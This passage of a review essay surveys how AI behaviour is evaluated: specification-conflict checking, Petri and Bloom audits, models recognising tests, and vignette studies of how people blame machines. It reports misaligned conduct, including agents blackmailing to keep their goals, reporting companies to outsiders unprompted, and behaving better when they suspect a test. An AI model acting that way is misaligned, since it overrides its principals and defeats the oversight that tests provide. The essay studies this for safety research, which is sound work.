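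Any two judges gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because leaving out established science made it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues treat such splits as evidence that the rules are worded unclearly, which seems right in this case. The splits also make the main results depend heavily on how the judges' votes are counted. If one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer, the share of the most divisive requests on which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

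### Checking the text instead of the models

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) object that models' behaviour is an indirect and unreliable guide to faults in the rules. Models may disagree because their training or abilities differ, and outsiders don't know which version of a specification a developer used to train a given model. Models may also agree on a case where the rules are defective, and a search for disagreement will then miss the defect.

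One case of agreement in Zhang and colleagues' results is hard to classify. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this broke the rules on presenting any point of view. The researchers attribute the result to a tension between those rules and the ones on factual accuracy. But if the rules do allow the essay, every model missed an acceptable answer, and the fault would lie in the models.

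Xie and colleagues' system, VERISPEC, looks for contradictions in the text itself. They applied it to the August 2026 version of the Model Spec in three steps:

1. Break the document into rules, still in ordinary language. Each of the 405 rules records when it applies, what it requires, and any examples or exceptions elsewhere in the document that affect its meaning.
2. Group the rules by topic and level of authority. Checking all pairs would take more than 80,000 comparisons, mostly between unrelated rules. The Model Spec has five levels of authority, and a higher-level rule overrides a lower one, so only rules at the same level can truly conflict. This left 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules.
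3. Give each group to a language model, Claude Opus 5, five times. To report a conflict, the model must describe a specific situation, explain why both rules apply and no answer satisfies both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

Two reviewers then checked each report independently and discussed any they disagreed on. The researchers compared VERISPEC with simpler methods that used the same model.

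| Method | Conflicts reported | Confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 | $4.92 |
| Whole document given to an AI agent | 9 | 0 | $27.66 |
| Text of one section at a time | 10 | 1 | $58.64 |
| Rules from one section at a time | 8 | 1 | $63.94 |
| VERISPEC's groups, no argument required | 221 | 3 | $47.46 |
| VERISPEC | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

The last two rows show that requiring an argument cut the reports from 221 to 13 without losing confirmed conflicts. Most of the false reports were apparent conflicts that an exception or example elsewhere in the document had already resolved. Grouping by topic helped too, because the conflicting rules were often in different sections.

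In one confirmed conflict, a user asks for explanatory comments in code that contains a syntax error and wants only the code returned. One rule forbids changes the user didn't ask for, and another is that code should normally run. In a second case, local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids it to mention the omission, but the Model Spec requires it both to obey the law and to tell the user about the omission. In a third, a user wants a fictional monologue defending slavery. One rule is to condemn human rights violations, and another is to help with creative work without imposing a view.

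The other two conflicts are more debatable. In one, a developer wants the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" translated for a program to read. One rule forbids comments in such output, and the other calls for pointing out false premises in a request. But a sentence to be translated isn't obviously a premise of the request. In the other conflict, a parent who has put a child at risk asks for reassurance that she isn't a bad mother. One rule allows but doesn't require the model to be polite to avoid making certain concerns worse, and the other forbids flattery. A model that declines to reassure her breaks neither rule, so the case doesn't meet the study's definition of a conflict, although the guidance is confusing. OpenAI responded positively to all five reports and began discussing them internally.

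VERISPEC is better than a behavioural test at showing that a particular rule is at fault, because it produces an argument that a person can check. It also takes few resources to run. But it detects only contradictions between two rules, so it would miss the gap in the self-defence case. Nobody knows how many conflicts the Model Spec contains, so we can't say what share VERISPEC found. We also don't know how often these conflicts arise in real conversations. Zhang and colleagues' method covers gaps and vague wording, and shows what models do when the rules don't settle a case.

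A developer could combine the two methods by first checking the text and repairing contradictions, then using disagreement among models to look for gaps. The conflicts VERISPEC finds would also make good test cases, and its requirement for an argument could help sort the cases where every model fails. Either method should use models from several developers. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) warns that models from one family share biases, so their agreement doesn't show that a rule is unambiguous.

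### When the format of the question changes the result

The test may also be at fault. Researchers often compare a model's *stated* preferences, such as whether it ranks truthfulness above privacy in general, with its *revealed* preferences, the choices it makes in detailed dilemmas. A gap between the two looks like a failure to act on declared values.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in 24 models, using 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas. It ranked each model's values in both ways and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they match and around 0 if they are unrelated. When models had to pick one of two options every time, Llama-3.1-405B had a correlation of about 0.2. Allowing "equal preference" or "depends" in the general questions raised it to about 0.7. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation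 to around zero or below for many models.

The models were the same throughout. The rankings exclude neutral answers, so allowing neutral answers in the general questions removes weak preferences and keeps firm ones. In the dilemmas, some models answered neutrally nearly every time, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. A developer could therefore report a large or small gap for the same model, depending on the format. Using the same format for every version makes a comparison fairer, but another format might still rank the versions differently.

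Telling a model its own stated ranking before the dilemmas did not reliably close the gap between that ranking and its choices, and for the Claude models it lowered the correlation between the two.

### Petri, an automated auditor

All these tests score single answers, whereas an AI agent may go wrong only after many steps. Setting up a long task by hand means inventing a company, its emails and its software, then reading through everything the agent did. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that does most of this work with three models:

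1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, which describes in ordinary language what to investigate, such as whether an agent would resort to blackmail to preserve its goals.
2. An *auditor* model plans a scenario and plays the user. It also invents the tools the agent can use and the results they return.
3. The *target* model responds, and the auditor adapts to what it does. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
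4. A *judge* model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, so that researchers can find the most worrying cases and read them.

The first study ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Their published overall scores for misaligned behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic describes the results as "very provisional", because 111 scenarios leave out many unusual situations and the auditor can only test situations it can generate and simulate.

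A follow-up on whistleblowing was more useful for design than the ranking. Some targets, working as agents in fictional companies, found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic reran the scenario, changing one feature at a time. Some models even tried to report a company for putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Whistleblowing fell when the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing, but removing the agent's explicit freedom to act on its own reduced it most consistently. Designers can change this feature, because a company deploying an agent chooses how much freedom its instructions give.

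The auditor improvises, so two runs of one seed instruction can differ a great deal. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes repeats hard to compare and the effect of one feature harder to isolate. The same problem makes red-teaming a poor way to compare designs. Two months after Petri, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced Bloom, which is better suited to measurement. A researcher chooses one behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios to estimate how often it occurs and how serious it is. The first results covered four behaviours in 16 models. However, these results are frequencies in invented scenarios, which may be very different from frequencies in use.

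### Making the tests more realistic

If a model recognises an audit as a test, it may behave better than it would in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this complicated the comparison with other models.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) tried to make the audits more realistic in two ways. A second model checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a rewrite if one seems unrealistic. The researchers also rewrote the seed instructions to add background detail and make opportunities to misbehave less obvious. They tested both changes on ten models. For Claude models, the median relative reduction in stated awareness of a test was 21.7% with the new instructions alone, 37.2% with the checker alone, and 47.3% with both. A 47.3% reduction means that a model that had mentioned a test in 40% of transcripts would now do so in about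 21%.

Some clues that a scenario is a test can't be removed without changing what is being tested. To test whether an agent will misuse confidential files, a scenario has to give it some, even if that looks suspicious.

Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunity to act, which now came later and among more routine material. A lower score could therefore mean that a model had declined to act or that it had missed the opportunity. Version 2.0 also added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181.

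A more direct approach is to build tests from real materials. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on the coding tasks didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic audits. An add-on called Dish goes further by running the model inside the actual software used to deploy it, so the model sees the same instructions and tools as it would in production (Meridian Labs, *Petri Dish*).

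Dish was released with Petri 3.0, when Anthropic also handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the move on 8 May. Anthropic said it wanted people to see the results as neutral, which was a reasonable concern because its own model had ranked first in the first study.

### How often models recognise a test

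Researchers can measure how well a model recognizes tests by asking it directly. In *EvalDetectBench* (September 2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that developer's older ones.

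The scores depend partly on how researchers measure them. Every model tended to rate real conversations with Claude as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini models, so the choice of real conversations could change the ranking. Changing the wording of the questions shifted the scores by up to 0.08.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how often models recognise tests unprompted. The alternative is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, which gives a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

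Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found such mentions in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Apollo had earlier reported 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate has not risen steadily. But Transformer, another news site, notes that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than its predecessors, so its true rate may be higher. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

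OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from *oversight gaming*, in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on 54,000 internal coding tasks. Tasks taken from real work probably give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented ones do, but OpenAI still lists awareness of testing as a limitation of its results.

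Models that recognise tests are a particular problem when choosing between versions. Suppose two versions of a model would each misbehave in 10% of real situations of a certain kind. If one recognises 40% of the tests and always behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 6% of tests and look safer. The bias can also go the other way, since a model may misbehave in a test because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake.

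### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress its awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

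Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested may also change other things about it. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, using open models, whose internal workings they could examine. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. They then fixed 5,000 of those neurons at their average activity in the rest of the reasoning. The share of answers that mentioned a test had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, and fell to at most 1.4%. Fixing a similar set of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

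In one of the models, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests fell too. They also fell in answers that had never mentioned a test, and the mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop, so the drop alone does not show that the model had been refusing because it thought it was in a test. The researchers then repeated the intervention while preserving the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. Mentions of a test stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals came back.

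So about half of the drop came from interfering with refusal directly. The rest could partly reflect unspoken awareness of being tested, which the intervention also seemed to weaken. This result covers one model and one kind of behaviour, but it means a developer can't simply switch off a model's awareness of testing and assume it will then behave as it would in real use.

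## Experiments on how people judge machines

When there is no formula for determining whether a system has failed, people have to judge its behaviour, and they may judge a machine differently from a person who did the same thing. Most of the evidence on this comes from *vignette experiments*, in which people read short descriptions of a situation and researchers vary the details at random.

In one of these descriptions, an excavator digs through an unmarked grave on a building site, and human remains turn up later. Some readers learn that a driver operated the excavator, and others that it was autonomous. Readers are assigned a version at random, so people who dislike technology should be about equally common in both groups, and any large difference in the answers should come from whether the excavator had a driver. Readers rated the autonomous excavator's action as more harmful and more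 wrong than the driver's.

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 80 experiments of this kind. The 5,904 participants all lived in the United States and took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version of each story, and nobody saw both human and machine versions. Participants rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was, and answered other questions, such as whether they liked the agent.

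### Accidents, gambles and biased decisions

People didn't always judge the machine more harshly. The table shows the average wrongness rating for three groups of stories, on a scale from 0 (extremely right) through 0.5 (neutral) to 1 (extremely wrong).

| Stories | Average wrongness | Judged more harshly |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents and a failed evacuation | Person below 0.5, machine above 0.5 | Machine |
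| Biased hiring, admissions, pay and policing | Above 0.75 | Person |
| Correcting an earlier bias | Below 0.4 | Machine |

In the car accident scenarios, a delivery vehicle hit a pedestrian or a dog. Either the victim ran into the road or the vehicle swerved to avoid a falling tree. On average, people thought a human driver had acted rightly and a driverless car wrongly, although neither had made an obvious mistake. They even rated the car's action as slightly more intentional than the human driver's.

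In the evacuation story, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can save half of them for certain, or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. People judged the algorithm much more harshly than the politician when the attempt to save everyone failed, and gave the politician more credit when it succeeded. They judged the two about equally for choosing to save half. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see the unlucky politician as someone who tried to do the right thing, and the unlucky algorithm as defective.

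In one scenario, an audit of a university admissions process found bias against Hispanic, African American or Asian applicants. People rated a human recruiter's bias as more intentional than an algorithm's and held the recruiter more responsible. They judged the recruiter's actions as only slightly more wrong, since they strongly disapproved of both. Even so, they were reluctant to replace the human with a machine. When the audit found that the new recruiter or algorithm had made admissions fairer, people tended to give the human more credit.

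### How much harm and intention count

To look for a pattern across the stories, the researchers modelled wrongness $W$ as a function of perceived harm $H$ and perceived intention $I$, both on scales from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constant and the adjustment for how severe each respondent tends to be, the model is

$$W = B_1H + B_2I + B_3HI$$

They fitted it separately to judgements of machines and of people, using more than 27,000 responses. Versions with and without the adjustment gave similar coefficients. One set was:

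| Agent | Harm, $B_1$ | Intention, $B_2$ | Harm × intention, $B_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Person | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

For a pure accident ($I = 0$), going from no harm to extreme harm raises the wrongness score by 0.345 if a machine caused it, but by only 0.182 if a person did. For a fully intentional action ($I = 1$), the increases are almost the same, at 0.648 for a machine and 0.695 for a person. Intention also affects judgments of people more than judgments of machines. If the harm is extreme, acting deliberately instead of accidentally adds 0.350 to a person's wrongness score and 0.135 to a machine's.

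Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. In *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, published in Scientific American, Hidalgo points out that a simple preference for humans doesn't explain this, because it would make machines look worse by the same amount in every situation.

The slogan exaggerates the difference, though. Harm alone accounts for over 40% of the variation in judged wrongness for both machines and humans, while intention alone accounts for at most 2%. The full model accounts for 43% of the variation for machines and 48% for humans. Outcomes therefore matter a great deal in judgments of both, and the main difference is that people make more allowance for accidents caused by humans than by machines.

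The model also relies on what the researchers call a "heroic assumption". Random assignment makes the two groups of readers comparable, but the model compares their judgements at equal levels of *perceived* harm and intention, which depend on the agent. For example, in the story where a pedestrian is injured after a tree falls, people rated the crash as considerably more harmful when a driverless car caused it, although the injury was the same. If a reader gives the driverless car's crash a harm score of 0.7 but would have given the driver's crash 0.6, matching the two agents at 0.7 compares different crashes. The simpler comparisons within each story don't have this problem.

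The stories also did not vary intention separately from the kind of wrong. Most of the cases where people judged humans more harshly involved unfairness, while most of the accidents involved physical harm. The researchers attribute the result for unfairness mostly to differences in perceived intention, but a better test would also include accidental unfairness and deliberate injury.

### Whether the machine seems to have a mind

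People may make less allowance for a machine's intentions because they doubt that it has any. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) tested this by describing machines with different levels of *agency*, the ability to plan and act, and *experience*, the ability to feel things such as pain or guilt. Their 625 British participants each read about either a human or one of four machines, each combining high or low agency with high or low experience. Everyone then judged the same nine stories, including the excavator and the failed evacuation.

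The differences between human and machine were mostly in the same direction as before, but smaller. The fitted formulas were

$$W_{\text{person}} = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI$$

$$W_{\text{machine}} = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI$$

A serious accident with a harm score of 0.8 and an intention score of 0.1 has a predicted wrongness of 0.38 for a person and 0.50 for a machine. If the intention score rises to 0.9, the predicted wrongness is slightly higher for the person (0.82) than for the machine (0.77).

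In the follow-up, as in the book, people gave more weight to harm when judging machines and to intention when judging each other. But the coefficient for intention on its own was slightly negative in the book and clearly positive in the follow-up. This is probably because the book included good deeds, which look better when they are deliberate, while all nine stories in the follow-up were about mistakes or misconduct. The idea that people judge each other by harm *multiplied by* intention is therefore a rough summary of one set of stories.

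Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo report that people judged machines more like humans when the machines had more agency, and that experience, the ability to feel, had no reliable effect. The average gap between the human and machine formulas, across all levels of harm and intention, was 0.030 for machines with high agency and 0.068 for those with low. However, they calculated these gaps after dropping terms that weren't statistically reliable in both versions of their model. When every term from the main version is kept, high agency narrows the gap from 0.100 to 0.043 for machines that can feel, but makes almost no difference for machines that can't (0.061 with low agency and 0.064 with high). Agency probably matters, but this experiment is weak evidence that experience doesn't.

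A survey of real systems suggests that both matter. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each person rated 13 of the 26. They measured *moral agency* by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems' average scores ranged from 23.2 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 54.6 for a Tesla with Full Self-Driving. An adult human scored 94.3 and a plate 9.3. The Tesla's score was close to a chimpanzee's, and ChatGPT's was close to a cat's.

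Among the AI systems, perceived ability to plan and perceived ability to feel predicted moral agency about equally well. These are correlations, so they don't show that changing either perception would change the moral judgement. People rated Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, highest on planning and self-control but fairly low on moral agency. They may have rated the car higher on moral agency because it can obviously kill somebody. Moral agency scores vary enough between systems that a result for one kind of machine may not apply to another.

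### Sacrificing one person to save four

The best-known difference in how people judge humans and robots concerns a dilemma in a coal mine. A runaway train will kill four miners unless a repairman, or a repair robot, switches it onto a side track where it will kill one. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report three studies that support an earlier finding that people blame the human more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but blame the robot more for doing nothing. According to Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo's summary, people judged a robot more as they would a human when it looked more human.

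Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 200 people and found only a slight difference in the same direction, which wasn't statistically significant. The sample was small for comparing two agents who each either act or do nothing, so the result doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests the difference may be smaller than it first appeared. The effect was stronger when the person on the side track was a relative of whoever had to decide.

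If people judge machines by outcomes, we might expect them to prefer whichever choice saves more lives. The mine dilemma doesn't isolate this preference, because it also contrasts acting with doing nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, that removed this contrast by making the agent rescue somebody whatever it chose. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident, so they evidently don't want robots to consider only the number of lives saved.

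### Whether people blame automated drivers more or less

Studies of automated driving disagree about whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Awad and colleagues found people blamed the machine less when a human and a machine shared the driving and both made a mistake, while Franklin and colleagues found people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about crashes involving either a self-driving car or a human driver. Participants consistently blamed the self-driving car more, especially when the crash was more severe.

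Some of this disagreement may come from the design of the stories. In Awad's experiment, the person and the machine share a car, so readers judging the machine also see a human who failed to prevent the crash. In the experiments by Hong and by Hidalgo and colleagues, each reader sees only one driver. Hidalgo and colleagues instead suggest that the results differ because their accidents came from bad luck and Awad's from mistakes. An experiment that varied both features would help separate these explanations.

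Outside driving, some evidence suggests that people blame machines less. In a study by Stuart and Kneer, 513 people read about a human, a corporation or an AI system whose decision put others at risk, for example by using a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. When harm resulted, people blamed the AI least. Manoli and colleagues report that people were also less willing to blame the AI after a bad outcome than after a neutral one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge machines by outcomes. Stuart and Kneer's explanation is that a bad outcome makes people look for a human who can answer for it.

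This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because Hidalgo's model predicts how wrong an action seems, not how much blame the agent gets. Someone could think it very wrong for a robot to pollute a water supply and still blame the company that owns it.

When people assign blame, who takes the final step may sometimes matter more than whether that agent is human. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) compared two kinds of cases. In one, a user tells an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack banks. In the other, the AI gives the instruction and the human decides to hack banks. In both, people put more blame on the agent that did the hacking.

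### When one AI misbehaves

Manoli and colleagues asked whether one AI's misconduct also changes people's opinion of other AIs. In their story, an office assistant disrupts everyone else's work by deliberately installing malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In a neutral version, the assistant follows the rules and installs ordinary software. Readers rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant and others like it were to do various immoral things.

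The first experiment had 720 participants and asked about chatbot assistants or human personal assistants as a group. The second had 684 participants, named the assistant Ezal, and asked about AIs and humans in general.

| Group rated | After the neutral act | After the misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
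| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of both groups. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in the ratings once the effects of the other factors were set aside. The damage was slightly but not significantly greater for chatbots. In the second experiment, the misconduct clearly lowered people's opinion of AIs in general but had almost no effect on their opinion of humans in general. This difference accounted for about 4% of the variation, calculated in the same way.

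The researchers describe the second result as a double standard in which people judge AIs more harshly. But even after reading about the misconduct, people rated AIs in general as less likely to behave badly than humans in general, at 3.61 against 4.15. Their opinion of AIs had started higher and fell more. It also seems reasonable to learn little about humanity from one bad colleague, since most people have met thousands of humans and know how much they vary.

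The second experiment changed the assistant's name, the breadth of the groups and the number of groups each person rated, so we can't tell which change produced the difference. But other work supports the idea that failures by AI affect opinions more widely. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. An algorithm's mistake lowered people's opinion of other algorithms more than an official's mistake lowered their opinion of other officials.

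The paper says that misconduct in the first experiment hurt the chatbot's own reputation more than the human assistant's, but the published averages show the reverse. The misconduct raised the score for expected immoral behaviour from 2.63 to 4.53 for the chatbot and from 2.67 to 5.30 for the human.

### Where jurors put an AI's share of the fault

American courts can't hold an AI system liable, because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues studied what jurors would do with any blame they felt the AI deserved. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one, an AI agent deletes a business's files from a shared server, and the victim has ignored two emails recommending backups. The jurors divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself, then divided it again among the other three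 after learning that the AI couldn't legally be at fault.

About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They blamed the AI more often when the company had helped cause the harm, as in the case of the deleted files (37% of answers), than when it had not, as in a case about a weight-loss plan (10%). Jurors who thought everyday AI systems had more of a mind were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

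In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors began with identical answers and then moved the AI's 15 points in three different ways:

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One juror gave the AI's share to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| One increased every share in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| One shifted blame to the victim and the user | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

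Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 73% moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. The standard here is that the company should receive all of the AI's share, so the figure includes jurors who increased every other share in proportion. A stricter count, of answers that gave the victim or the user more than a proportional increase, comes to 27%. The result therefore depends heavily on where one thinks the blame should go.

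Hidalgo and colleagues had found that people held a company more responsible for an offensive advertisement when an AI designed it than when a human marketer did. This result may be compatible with the juror study's, since nobody in the advertising stories was a careless user or a victim who could have prevented the harm. The juror study had no version in which a human employee deleted the files, so it can't show whether people blame an AI more or less than they would blame a person.

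Finally, the researchers tested whether jurors would change their findings after learning how the law would use those findings to set the payment. Under some rules, a victim with half the fault gets nothing. Jurors who learned of such a rule rarely moved the victim's share across that threshold. They did so in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who hadn't learned of one. But one juror lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, which let the victim recover some money, and gave the same reasons as before. Small changes like this would not show up in an experiment where the answers have no consequences.

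### What short stories and national samples leave out

Readers of a vignette learn what happened and why, often in two or three sentences. After a real accident, people may not know for weeks whether the software failed, and they hear competing accounts from the company, the victims and the press. Hidalgo and colleagues defend short vignettes by arguing that most people will learn about robots' actions from news and social media. That is a fair argument for studies of public opinion, but a nurse who works with a robot every day may judge its actions differently from someone who reads about them.

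Replacing the human driver in a scenario with a driverless car changes more than the agent. The car has a manufacturer that could have tested it longer, and every car with the same software might make the same mistake. Participants who judge the car more harshly may be considering these differences rather than applying a different standard to the same action. Asking them about the manufacturer would help show which they are doing.

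Judgements of one action also don't show whether people want a machine to make such decisions at all. A person could forgive a machine for a particular mistake and still object to machines making that kind of decision. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, report nine studies suggesting that people don't want machines to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind.

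Nearly all of the participants whose nationality is known were American or British. Hidalgo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other cultures or at other times. The Moral Machine, an online survey, found that opinions about what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash vary between countries. Within Hidalgo and colleagues' American sample, characteristics such as gender and education typically shifted ratings by only about 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, but these shifts can add up. Their model predicts that a religious Hispanic man would rate a machine's action as 0.16 more intentional than a non-religious white woman would.

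They also collected their data before ChatGPT appeared. Many of their participants had probably never talked to a capable AI system, whereas Nguyen and colleagues note that almost half of American adults had used a chatbot by June 2026. Repeating the original stories now would show whether that experience has changed people's judgements.

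## Using people's judgements to decide what counts as a failure

A red team can use people's judgements to set the threshold for failure, decide which failures are most serious, and suggest where to look for more. This is most useful when no formula captures what people care about, which can be true even of something as measurable as driving.

Many simulated tests of self-driving cars fail a car only if it leaves its lane, so a car that runs a red light can still pass. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked 50 people to rate simulated drives from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). Participants rated drives that broke the lane rule as less safe than drives that kept to it, so the rule put the threshold for failure in roughly the right place. But the rule doesn't measure severity. When the car left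 its lane, participants rated the drive as significantly less safe if there were obstacles on the road, while the rule records the same failure with or without them. Obstacles made no significant difference to the ratings when the car stayed in its lane.

The ratings also depended on the rater's role. People felt safer when they could control the car's speed from a keyboard. This may be partly because the driving was safer, since they could slow down when they saw trouble, but a team comparing two designs should give its raters the same role for both. Most participants came from academic computer science, and other people might set the threshold elsewhere.

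### Four failures of a delivery robot

Suppose a company is testing a robot that delivers groceries along pavements, and its red team has found four failures. Engineers score each failure from 0 to 10 for the injury it typically causes, and a sample of local residents scores it from 0 to 10 for how unacceptable it is. The team can run 1,000 simulated trips to find more failures of these four kinds, and divides the trips in proportion to the scores. The figures are invented.

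| Failure | Physical harm | Trips | Public judgement | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls out in front of a cyclist, who breaks a wrist | 6 | 600 | 5 | 250 |
| Rolls over an adult's foot | 3 | 300 | 3 | 150 |
| Stops on a kerb ramp, leaving a wheelchair user in the road | 1 | 100 | 8 | 400 |
| Records people through ground-floor windows | 0 | 0 | 4 | 200 |

The blocked ramp moves from third place to first, and the recording from last to third. The number of failures also depends on the threshold. If the team counts a score of 4 or more as a failure, the robot has one failure when scored by physical harm and three when scored by public judgement.

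A search guided only by physical harm would never target the fourth failure, because filming somebody through a window injures nobody and always scores zero for harm. The residents could have suggested this failure before the robot recorded anyone.

These scores leave out how often each failure happens. If the robot rolls over feet ten times as often as any other failure happens, that failure gets a total of 30 and ranks first in both columns. Better information about frequency could therefore change the priorities as much as the residents' opinions do.

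The choice of score can also change which design looks best. Slowing the robot down at crossings would protect cyclists but leave it on the ramp longer. The company could treat injury and public judgement as two criteria with separate thresholds, so that keeping ramps clear can't offset broken wrists.

All of this assumes residents use the scale the same way, but one person's 8 may be another's 5. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) takes up this problem by studying how responsive different groups' safety ratings are to severity.

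### Forty million choices about crashes

The Moral Machine is an online game about self-driving cars that can't avoid a crash. In each question, the player picks one of two outcomes. The outcomes vary in whether the car has to swerve and whether the possible victims are people or pets, young or old, male or female, fit or unfit, of high or low status, many or few, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or illegally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 40 million decisions, in ten languages, by people in 233 countries and territories.

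The researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately by comparing how often players spared a group with and without it. For age, the effect is

$$P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

averaged over all the other features. If players spared young people 70% of the time and old people 30% of the time, the effect would be 0.4. Players generally preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

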